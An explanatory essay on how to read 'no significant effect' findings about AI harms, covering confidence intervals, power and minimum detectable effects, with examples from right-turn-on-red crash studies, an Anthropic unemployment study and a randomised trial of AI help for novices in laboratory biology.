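# Interpreting null results about the harms of AI

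## What "no significant effect" does and does not say

Researchers have spent several years trying to measure whether artificial intelligence puts people out of work, worsens their mental health, sways their votes or helps attackers. Many of these studies end in a null result, which means that the estimated effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Papers usually report this as "no significant effect". A journalist may shorten the phrase to "no effect", a company may cite it as proof of safety, and a critic may dismiss it because the study was small. Either the company or the critic can be right, and the same paper usually gives numbers that would help to settle the matter, within a line or two of the phrase.

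### Estimates and intervals

Suppose two research teams study whether AI reduces employment among young office workers. Both compare occupations that use AI heavily with occupations that hardly use it, and both estimate a fall of 0.5%. The first team surveyed a few hundred people, while the second had payroll records for tens of thousands. Call the first study Wide and the second Narrow, after the widths of their confidence intervals.

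| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in employment | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Standard error | 4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −8.3% to +7.3% | −1.5% to +0.5% |
| p-value | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Power, if the true fall is 3% | about 12% | over 99% |

The estimate is the single best guess from the data. Another sample of workers would have given a slightly different one. The standard error (SE) measures this variation as the typical distance between a study's estimate and the value it would give with unlimited data. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level, usually 95%. At that level, it extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and if a team repeated a sound study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

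The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the study's, if AI had no effect and the study's assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when this probability is below 5%, which does not mean the result is important.

A study can go wrong by chance in two directions. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists, and the 5% threshold holds these to about one in twenty. A false negative is a null result where an effect does exist, and the threshold gives no protection against it. That protection comes from power, the probability that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If AI had really cut employment by 3%, the Wide team would have missed it roughly seven times in eight, while the Narrow team would almost never have missed it. (The same arithmetic,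 run backwards, gives the smallest effect that a design can reliably detect.)

Readers who take a high p-value as reassurance will misread the table. Wide is the study that provides almost no information about whether there is an effect, even though its p-value of 0.90 looks like strong evidence that there is none.

### Three kinds of null result

Suppose a labour ministry would want to act on a fall of 3%. Wide's interval includes that fall and much larger ones, so Wide is an inconclusive null, meaning that its interval still includes harms large enough to matter. Narrow's interval stops at a fall of 1.5%, so Narrow is a bounded null, meaning that its interval excludes every harm above a stated size. A fall of 1% is still compatible with Narrow's data, and among a million workers that is ten thousand jobs. Someone has to judge whether ten thousand jobs are negligible before seeing the data,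 and equivalence tests build that judgement into the statistics.

A null result can also be precise and biased. Suppose AI cut employment in the heavily exposed occupations by 4.5%, while over the same months high interest rates cut employment in the comparison occupations by 4% and didn't affect the exposed ones. The difference between the two groups would again be 0.5%. The Narrow team would report the same estimate, standard error, interval and p-value as before, but the true effect would be far outside the interval. The standard error measures only sampling error, so adding more payroll records would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

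The p-value cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. If Narrow's estimate and standard error were both eight times as large, the estimate would be a fall of 4%, with an interval from a fall of 11.8% to a rise of 3.8%, and the p-value would still be 0.32. An inconclusive null and a bounded null can therefore have the same p-value, and so can a sound study and a biased one. Readers can use the interval to tell a bounded null from an inconclusive one, but they cannot detect bias from the statistical output. For that, they need to know how the researchers chose their comparison group and what else happened to it.

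The same contrast appears in medicine. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes two hypothetical trials of a drug that doctors would adopt if it cut bad outcomes by a fifth. Both trials have p-values near 0.2. In the trial with 400 patients, the interval runs from 48% fewer bad outcomes to 18% more. In the trial with 8,000, it runs from 13% fewer to 4% more, which rules out the benefit doctors wanted. Many papers would describe both results as "no significant difference". *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) makes the general point that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

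Researchers often misstate what a non-significant result means. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a count of 137 negative statements in psychology abstracts. In 23% of them, researchers inferred from a non-significant result that the effect did not exist in the population, and in only 18% did they correctly report just that the result was non-significant. Most of the rest said there was no difference in the sample, which leaves open whether there is one among people outside the study.

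### Right turns at red lights

Misreadings of this kind have shaped public policy. Ezra Hauer, a traffic safety researcher, described three past cases in *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004) and concluded that significance testing was unfit for use. The best known case concerns American drivers turning right on red.

From 1972 Virginia allowed right turns on red only where a sign permitted them. In 1975 its legislature, wanting to save fuel, asked whether to keep, drop or change that rule. Parker, Jordan and colleagues (1976), in *Right Turn on Red*, counted crashes at 20 intersections for a year before the signs went up and a year after. Total crashes rose from 308 to 337. Crashes with injuries rose from 43 to 60, and crashes with only property damage from 265 to 277. Nobody died in either year. Traffic had grown too, so the team compared crashes per million trips, which rose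 from 1.79 to 1.86, or about 4%. Neither the total nor either type of crash changed significantly, and the team concluded that the signs had not led to more accidents. In the covering letter to the governor, the highway commissioner and the state's safety director wrote that they could discern "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians". The letter used "significant" in its everyday sense, not the statistical sense used in the study.

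This null result is inconclusive. A rough interval based on the crash counts, treating crashes as independent events and adjusting for the extra traffic, runs from an 11% fall in total crashes to a 21% rise. For injury crashes, it runs from a fall of about 10% to almost a doubling.

The Virginia team did not overlook an obvious harm, since most of the 17 additional injury crashes must have had causes other than turns on red, chance included. Only ten crashes in the second year definitely involved a turn on red, and none of them injured anyone. Two injury crashes possibly involved one. The earlier studies had mixed results. In Oklahoma the crash rate at 79 intersections fell by 4.7%, and an Indiana researcher found more injury crashes but fewer crashes overall. Parker and colleagues judged that only one of the seven available studies met their own requirements for design and sampling. Their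 weak step was to then treat the general agreement among the studies as evidence. Small studies will mostly agree on "no significant change" whether or not a moderate harm exists, so their agreement is informative only when someone pools the numbers and looks at the resulting interval.

Virginia's general rule, which lets drivers turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, took effect in January 1977. By 1980 every state had adopted the rule. Null results were only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. *Right Turn on Red: Energy-Saving Measure or Unsafe Maneuver?* recounts that twenty-seven states already had the rule by July 1975, and that Congress made it a condition of federal help with energy conservation programmes that year.

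Larger studies later found that crashes increased. In *Adoption of right turn on red*, Zador, Moshman and Marcus used police records from six states that had changed their laws, including Virginia, and three that had not. They estimated that crashes involving right turns at traffic lights rose by 21%. *Right-Turn-on-Red and Accidents* (Joksch, 1982) broke the same data down more finely and put the rise at 14%. The increases were larger for pedestrians and cyclists. *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981) followed monthly accident counts in New York, Ohio, Wisconsin and New Orleans. Accidents in which a vehicle turning right at a light struck a pedestrian rose by 43% to 107%, depending on the place, and those involving cyclists rose by 72% to 123%. The rule took effect on three different dates across these places, and accidents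 rose at each one, so coincidence is unlikely. The police reports also help explain the increase. Drivers waiting to turn look left for a gap in the traffic, and most of the people they hit came from the right.

The harm was real, but turns on red accounted for only 1% to 3% of all pedestrian and cyclist accidents in the places studied, and few of the victims died. The Virginia count could hardly have detected harm that small. Parker and colleagues tested the total of about 300 crashes a year, most of them between cars, and their crash table mentions three that involved pedestrians. Even if turns on red had doubled that number, the total would barely have changed.

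### Absence of evidence

The standard warning against this mistake is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when its result was not significant, since such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about existed. They declared the treatments equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had given a significant result, but the pooled trials showed that the drugs cut deaths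 by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognise the value of the treatment because most of the individual trials seemed to have found nothing.

Altman and Bland applied the warning to public health, where the possible effect is a harm and people who cite "no evidence" often want to leave things as they are. They asked whether anyone could be comfortable treating the lack of clear evidence on pesticide residues or television violence as proof that the risk is negligible.

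Their title has since become a slogan, and people can misuse it in the other direction. Someone convinced that AI destroys jobs can answer every null result with "absence of evidence", even the Narrow study. They would take a significant fall in employment as confirmation, and a null result, however precise, as a sign that the researchers had not looked hard enough. No study could then count against the claim, so nobody could test it, and a government would have no good reason to act on it. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* treats ignoring an informative null as just as much an error as the more familiar one of counting an uninformative null against a theory. According to the paper, researchers have done both, with no coherent reason for choosing one reading over the other.

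In "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", Altman and Bland conceded that nobody can prove the absence of a relation. But they advised researchers to look for evidence against one where the stakes are high, and to report the size of the association with its uncertainty.

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected the harm. Philosophers of statistics call this severity. *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound* (Haig, 2016) uses Mayo and Spanos's version, in which data give no good evidence for a hypothesis if the test had very little capacity to show that it was false. By this standard, Wide's null hardly supports the hypothesis that AI has cut young workers' employment by less than 3%, because Wide had only about one chance in eight of a significant result if the fall was really 3%. Narrow was nearly certain to give one, so its null supports the hypothesis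 well, provided that the comparison was sound. How far it should move a particular reader also depends on what that reader believed beforehand. A critic can still reject Narrow, but citing "absence of evidence" is no longer enough. The critic has to name the assumption that failed, for example because interest rates hit only the comparison group, so that other people can check whether it did.

A study can miss a real harm because it has low power, the outcome is rare, the comparison is diluted, the groups follow diverging trends, or an average hides severe effects on a few people. Researchers can use equivalence tests to check whether a harm is smaller than a stated margin, and Bayesian updating to work out how much a null result should change a belief.

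## Power and the smallest effect a study can detect

Low power is the easiest of these problems to check. Readers can use a study's standard error to calculate the smallest effect the study was likely to detect, and most papers report the standard error or enough information to work it out.

At the 5% level, an estimate counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. Now suppose that AI does have an effect. If a team could repeat its study many times, the estimates would form a bell curve centred on the true effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the curve would lie beyond the threshold and half would fall short, so the study would have a power of 50%. To get a power of 80%, the centre of the curve has to move further out, until four-fifths of the curve lies beyond the threshold. In any bell curve, four-fifths of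 the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true effect must therefore exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that would produce a significant result in a given design with a stated probability, usually 80%. The 80% is a convention, and it leaves a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of that size. A team that wants 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the calculation, which gives an MDE of about 3.2 standard errors.

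The Wide study, with a standard error of 4 points, has an MDE of 11.2 points, so it could reliably detect only a very large fall in employment. Narrow's MDE is 1.4 points, well below the 3% fall that the labour ministry cared about. Power falls quickly below the MDE. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) puts it at 50% for a true effect of two standard errors, 17% for one and 10% for 0.65.

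### How many people a study needs

Many harms are yes-or-no outcomes: a worker loses a job or keeps it, and an employee falls for a fraudulent email or doesn't. For these, the formula turns into a rule for sample size. If a share p of a group has the outcome, and the group has n people, the variance of the measured share is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent groups add up, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting the difference d equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for n gives

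n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16 p(1 − p)/d²

people in each group, where p is the average of the two groups' rates. To detect a change of 10 percentage points in something that happens to about half of people, a study needs 16 × 0.25/0.01, or 400 in each group. The World Bank blog Development Impact, in *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*, simulated an experiment of that size with an equivalent effect, and its power was 80.7%.

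For unemployment that starts at 3%, the rule gives these figures:

| Rise to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | about 760 |
| 3% to 4% | about 5,400 |
| 3% to 3.5% | about 20,000 |
| 3% to 3.1% | about 470,000 |

Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Large samples cost money, and Gelman and Carlin point out that researchers who must submit a power calculation have a strong motive to assume a large effect, because this makes a small sample look adequate. Even honest calculations can go wrong, because researchers have to guess the outcome's base rate and variability in advance, and fewer people may take part than planned. A trial of chatbots in a biology laboratory, for example, proved too small. It is therefore worth recalculating the MDE once the actual standard error is known.

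### What enlarges the standard error

The rule of 16 assumes two equal groups of people whose outcomes are independent of each other. Studies of AI often violate both assumptions.

When the groups are unequal, the smaller one matters most. The general formula, from Development Impact's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, is

MDE = 2.8 × σ × √(1/N_C + 1/N_T)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, after allowing for anything else that the analysis controls for, and N_C and N_T are the numbers of people in the comparison group and the exposed group. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 workers, but only 200 of them work for firms that have handed tasks to AI. The MDE is then 3.6 times what it would have been with 5,000 workers in each group. Adding a million more workers to the comparison group would lower it by about 1%. The headline sample size can therefore mislead readers badly, and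 they should look for the number of exposed people first.

Clustering has a similar effect. Pupils in the same school or workers in the same firm tend to resemble each other, so each additional member of a cluster contributes less new information. The evaluation organisation 3ie notes that the more alike the members of a cluster are, the more observations a study needs. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are no more alike than people in different clusters to 1 if their outcomes are identical. If a trial gave a companion chatbot to whole schools of 100 pupils and then measured depression, even a ρ of 0.05 would make the variance almost six times as large, and 5,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 840 independent ones.

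Most employment studies have a version of this problem, because they assign an exposure score to a whole occupation. If software firms stop hiring for any reason, thousands of programmers are affected at once. Surveys that return to the same people or occupations every month also contain less information than the same number of independent observations would. Burlig and colleagues (2020) cite a 2004 result by Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan that analysts who ignore such correlation over time can get standard errors that are too small. This is usually a concern because it produces false positives, but it also makes a null result's interval too narrow and its MDE too low, so readers can mistake an inconclusive null for a bounded one.

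### Anthropic's study of unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, looked for rising unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. Both are economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

The study scored about 800 occupations by the share of working time spent on tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Tasks that Claude did on its own counted in full, and tasks where it assisted a person counted half. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, scored zero.

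Massenkoff and McCrory then compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores to those who scored zero. They used a difference-in-differences design, measuring how the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rates came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US rate. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

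To their credit, the researchers also gave a ballpark estimate, based on the confidence interval, that they could have detected differential increases "on the order of 1 percentage point".

A one-point rise would increase the exposed group's unemployment rate by a third, since only 3% were unemployed to begin with. It would be hard to notice without a comparison group, because it would only bring these workers up to 4%, the national rate in November 2026 according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A* (2026) put the civilian labour force at 170.3 million in September. A quarter of that is about 43 million people, so a one-point rise would mean roughly 430,000 more people out of work.

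"Detectable" also means less here than in a power calculation. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If Massenkoff and McCrory took their 1 point from the width of the interval, it is the smallest *estimate* that would have been significant. A *true* rise of 1 point would produce a significant estimate only half the time. The standard error would be 1/1.96, or 0.51 points, so the 80% MDE would be about 1.4 points. The table applies this to rises of different sizes.

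| True extra rise in the exposed group | Unemployment rate in that group | Additional people unemployed | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.5% | about 210,000 | about 17% |
| 1 point | 4% | about 430,000 | about 50% |
| 1.4 points | 4.4% | about 610,000 | about 80% |
| 3 points | 6% | about 1.3 million | over 99% |

The chances in the last column are reconstructed, because the main text of the paper gives no standard error. If the 1 point was the upper end of the interval, the standard error is slightly smaller than the one used here, because the estimate was a little above zero.

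The null result is most useful for judging the bottom row, a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. Massenkoff and McCrory call this a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", after the crisis of 2007 to 2009, in which US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. Such a rise would be about six standard errors from zero. Anyone who believed in early 2026 that AI had already caused it would need a reason other than the study's size for why it didn't appear in the survey. The more extreme case, in which everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs was laid off, would have raised the group's unemployment rate to 43%.

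But the design would miss a rise of half a point about five times in six, so the null result is weak evidence about whether 200,000 people have lost their jobs to AI.

The estimate is also an average over more than three years. If AI had no effect until the last six months of the data and then raised unemployment in the exposed group by 3 percentage points, the average rise would be only about half a point. A null result for the whole period is therefore much weaker evidence against a recent surge than against a steady effect.

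Massenkoff and McCrory repeated the analysis with other definitions of the exposed group, from the top half of workers to the top 5%. Unemployment was flat or fell in each. They also looked separately at workers aged 22 to 25 and at claims for unemployment insurance, and again found no clear effects. These checks make it less likely that one arbitrary cutoff hid a harm, but they do less to address low power, because narrowing the exposed group from 25% of workers to 5% increases the standard error. If the comparison group stayed the same, the minimum detectable effect would grow by almost 80%, to about 2.5 percentage points, by the formula for unequal groups.

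A study that rules out a large rise in unemployment also does not rule out every kind of job loss. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that young people who cannot find a first job may leave the labour force instead. Rainey reports that the US labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, and that unemployment fell that month because people stopped looking. Those totals do not show how many people, if any, left because of AI, but a study of unemployment rates would not count any who did.

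News coverage included very little of this. Axios, in *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), accurately quoted the sentence about an effect "indistinguishable from zero". It left out the 1-point limit, which appears in the next paragraph of the paper, and told readers that exposed workers had not become unemployed at "meaningfully higher rates". The study had about an even chance of missing a rise of a third, which most people would call meaningful.

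### Power calculated from the result

People who want to know whether a null result is informative often ask for the power of the finished study. The request is reasonable, but a common way of answering it is worthless. The analyst treats the study's own estimate as the true effect and computes the probability of a significant result, which statisticians call "observed power". *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) listed 19 journals that had published articles advocating power calculations after the experiment. Two of those journals asked authors for the calculations when a result was not significant. Popular software printed observed power automatically.

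Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power is the p-value in another form, because both depend only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and any higher p-value gives less. Narrow has a p-value of 0.32 and an observed power of 17%. A study with an estimate and a standard error eight times as large would have the same observed power, even though it could detect only very large effects.

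A critic can use observed power to dismiss any null result as underpowered, because in an ordinary test every non-significant result has low observed power. Narrow would almost always have detected a 3% fall, yet its observed power of 17% makes it look useless. Defenders of a null can also make a mistake by treating high observed power as support for "no effect". Observed power rises as a result gets closer to significance, so by that reasoning the studies with the strongest evidence of an effect would best support the claim that there is none.

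Development Impact used 10,000 simulated experiments to demonstrate the problem, all with a real effect and a true power of about 81%. In the experiments that missed the effect, observed power averaged only 30%. An analyst would have concluded that the design was poor, although it was good and the team was just unlucky. In a second set of simulations, the true effect was much smaller and the true power was only 11%. An unlucky team could get a large estimate in the wrong direction, compute an observed power of 78%, and feel confident in the result.

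The MDE does not have this defect, because it is calculated from the standard error alone, which varies much less from sample to sample than the estimate does. In the same simulations, the MDE was close to its true value whether or not the result was significant. It adds no information to the standard error, as Development Impact concedes, but it is useful because it is in units that readers can compare with a harm they care about. For example, "we would probably have missed a rise in unemployment from 3% to 4%" is easier for a minister to understand than "SE = 0.51", which means little to most people.

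An MDE describes a study's design and does not set an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey give an example in which the estimate is 2 and the standard error is just over 1, so the result narrowly misses significance. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not rule out a true effect of 4, even though the design would have detected an effect that large about 97% of the time. A study can also rule out effects smaller than its MDE. Narrow's MDE is 1.4%, but if its estimate had been zero, its interval would have excluded any fall of more than 1%. Once the data are in, readers can use the interval to bound the effect and the MDE to judge whether the study was capable of finding the harm.

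Statisticians still disagree about calculating power after a study is finished. Tanboga advises never doing it, since the confidence interval already contains all the information about precision. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) reports that the recent literature contains many contradictory claims about power, sometimes from the same authors. Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for different calculations. Calculating power from the study's own estimate is useless, but it is sensible to calculate it for an effect size from outside the study, such as the smallest harm that would matter to policy. David McKenzie of the World Bank and Chris Woodruff did this for experiments on business training and found that most had low power to detect even a 25% or 50% increase in profits. Tian, Coupé and colleagues (2025), in *Power to the researchers*, tested a method for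 such calculations on simulated data, then applied it to 23 funded studies to compare their actual power with what the funding applications had promised.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that are statistically significant. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is well below that, only estimates inflated by chance will be significant.

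If AI really cut employment by 3%, Wide's estimate would have to show a fall of at least 7.8%, more than twice the true effect, to be significant. That would happen about one time in nine, and the significant estimates would show an average fall of almost 10%. Gelman and Carlin call the ratio between the average significant estimate and the true effect the exaggeration ratio. It is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%. When power is below 10%, a significant result also has a serious chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

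Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, which reported that the most attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first children, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference above about 6.5 points could have been significant. The known influences on the sex of babies mostly shift the proportion by less than 2 points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of attractiveness to be well under 1 point. The sample, though large for many purposes, was far too small to detect such an effect. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant result from this study would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The average exaggeration would be 25-fold for a true difference of 0.3 points and 77-fold for 0.1 points.

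Most small studies of a moderate AI harm would therefore find no statistically significant effect, while a few would report an alarming effect several times its true size. The alarming results would attract attention, and when a bigger study then found a much smaller effect, it would look like a refutation even though the harm was real.

Exaggerated results can also lead to new inconclusive nulls. In Tanboga's example, a small trial suggests that a drug cuts bad outcomes by 35%, so doctors plan a second trial with 500 patients, enough to detect an effect of that size. The true reduction is only 8%, so the second trial finds no significant effect. People then say that the result failed to replicate, when the problem was that the first estimate was too high. Researchers who plan a study of AI's harms around the most striking published figure risk the same outcome. They would do better to plan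 the study to detect the smallest harm that would matter.

Massenkoff and McCrory's one significant finding was an estimated 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations, which they described as "just barely" significant. An estimate that barely reaches significance in noisy data may well be too large, though the effect may still be real.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio does little to help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends that they instead report the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or correct the estimate for the bias. The disagreement is mostly about which number to report. Readers can do a rough check themselves. If the smallest estimate that could have been significant is implausibly large, neither a significant result nor a null result from that study deserves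 much trust.

### Two null results from experiments on AI agents

When interpreting a null result, it matters how the result is worded and roughly how small an effect the study could have detected. Two papers from 2026 illustrate this. Both report experiments on AI systems and neither measures harm to people, but the same reasoning would apply to studies that do.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents can pool private information by trading. The first wave had 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three agents, and the final price showed how close they had come to the right answer. Several changes made no significant difference to accuracy, including telling the agents to think ahead, letting them post comments and giving them more rounds of trading. Galanis writes in the introduction that these factors had no statistically significant impact,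 but in the abstract that accuracy "does not improve", a firmer claim that leaves no room for an improvement too small for the experiment to detect. The starting price also made no detectable difference on average, but it did matter in the hardest type of market.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied AI agents whose outside tools, such as databases, sometimes return wrong data without an error message. Their software detects suspicious results and sends the agent a warning with a list of other tools to try. Across four models, these warnings raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. When they varied the warning, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, but changing the amount of diagnostic detail or the timing made no detectable difference.

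The rule of 16 gives a rough estimate of the MDE. Panthi and Abdelfattah's main test used 80 tasks for each version with each model. At that size, with a fifth of tasks completed, the MDE is about 18 points. The warning's entire benefit was 17 points, and a comparison with 80 tasks for each version would miss a difference half that large nearly three times in four. Running the same tasks under both versions, as they did in the main test, can make a comparison more precise than the rule assumes. But unless the comparisons of detail and timing were much larger or more precise than this, either could still have a moderate effect.

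## A trial that proved too small: chatbots in a biology laboratory

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology proved too small, despite a careful power calculation. Security specialists worry that chatbots could teach untrained people the skills needed to make a dangerous virus. By early 2025 one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew how much that ability would help a beginner working in a laboratory. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with an AI model than they could without it.

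Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain a null result.

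Each participant worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The three "core" tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from scratch, and the main outcome was whether a person completed all three. Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial began, and registered their detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

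### The plan and the result

The team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement and so allows a slightly smaller difference to count as significant. They needed about 75 people in each group and recruited almost exactly that number.

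In the end, five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks (6.6%), and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.759. (A one-sided p-value goes above 0.5 when the estimate points in the unexpected direction.)

The planning figure of 18.8% came from separate guesses about each task. The team expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Since a participant had to succeed at all three tasks, the two overestimates compounded.

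Having so few successes made the data less noisy in percentage points, because the variance of a share shrinks as the share approaches zero. If AI had still added 21.6 points, taking the success rate from 6.6% to about 28%, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. But AI probably multiplies people's chances instead of adding a fixed number of points. Doubling a rate of 18.8% adds almost 19 points, while doubling a rate of 6.6% adds fewer than 7. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that smaller difference.

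Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so from a starting rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to about 12% and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to about 17%. The original plan allowed a 10% chance of missing an odds ratio of 2.9, but at the actual success rate that chance was more than a quarter.

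Unlike observed power, these figures do not depend on the trial's own estimate of the effect, but they may overstate the trial's ability to detect a real effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result under the exact test the team used. An odds ratio of 3 would produce about 13 on average, so the chance of reaching significance would be only somewhat better than even. If the AI group had had ten successes, twice as many as the internet group, the paper would have reported "no significant difference".

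### What the finer outcomes added

Completing all three core tasks is the outcome closest to the feared harm, but measuring only that discards most of the information about what people achieved. Someone who finished two tasks and nearly finished the third counts the same as someone who gave up in the first week. The trial also measured outcomes that more people reached.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | When chosen |
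|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | In advance, as the main outcome |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | In advance |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | In advance |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | In advance |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | In advance |
| A "typical" task, from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Afterwards |

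The clearest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, also called cell culture. The AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the other group, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, though the team had planned that comparison as exploratory. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues write that AI access "did improve" performance on this task, which is a stronger claim than the result for all participants supports. They tested four single tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.059 or lower would still be about one in five.

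The team had also defined a partial milestone for each task in advance. More people in the AI group reached it in three of the four tasks after the warm-up, and the rates for virus production were nearly equal at 13%. None of these differences was significant.

An exploratory analysis split the four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These 21 leads are not independent evidence, because the same 153 people attempted all the tasks, and they had to pass the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. Hong and colleagues used a model that takes the order of the steps into account. Depending on the task, it estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than leading at 21 of 22 independent steps would be.

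The team calculated the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing how few people finished. They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, so that the result for each task informed the estimates for the others, and the model allowed for differences in participants' skill. The estimate's range of 0.74 to 2.62 is a 95% credible interval, which means that, given a prior belief and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies within it. The upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI improves success on a typical task of this kind.

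Pooling produces a narrower range, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common. The estimate for a typical task also differs from the effect on completing several tasks. If AI raised the success rate 1.42-fold on each of three unrelated tasks, it would raise the share of people who completed all three almost threefold. The tasks in the trial were related, and AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA, so the model's estimate for the whole core sequence was lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

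### No uplift, no large uplift or modest uplift

A forum post about the trial is titled *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, although its text correctly reports that AI access "did not significantly improve" completion. The title overstates the result, because on the main outcome alone, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Active Site reads the data more cautiously, as giving "some confidence" that there was no large effect. Whether that is right depends on whether one measures "large" in percentage points or as a ratio. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial therefore excludes the gain of 21.6 points in the original plan, and any other gain above about 7 points, but it does not exclude a doubling of the internet group's success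 rate. The result is a bounded null for someone worried about an extra 15 points and an inconclusive null for someone worried about twice as many capable people.

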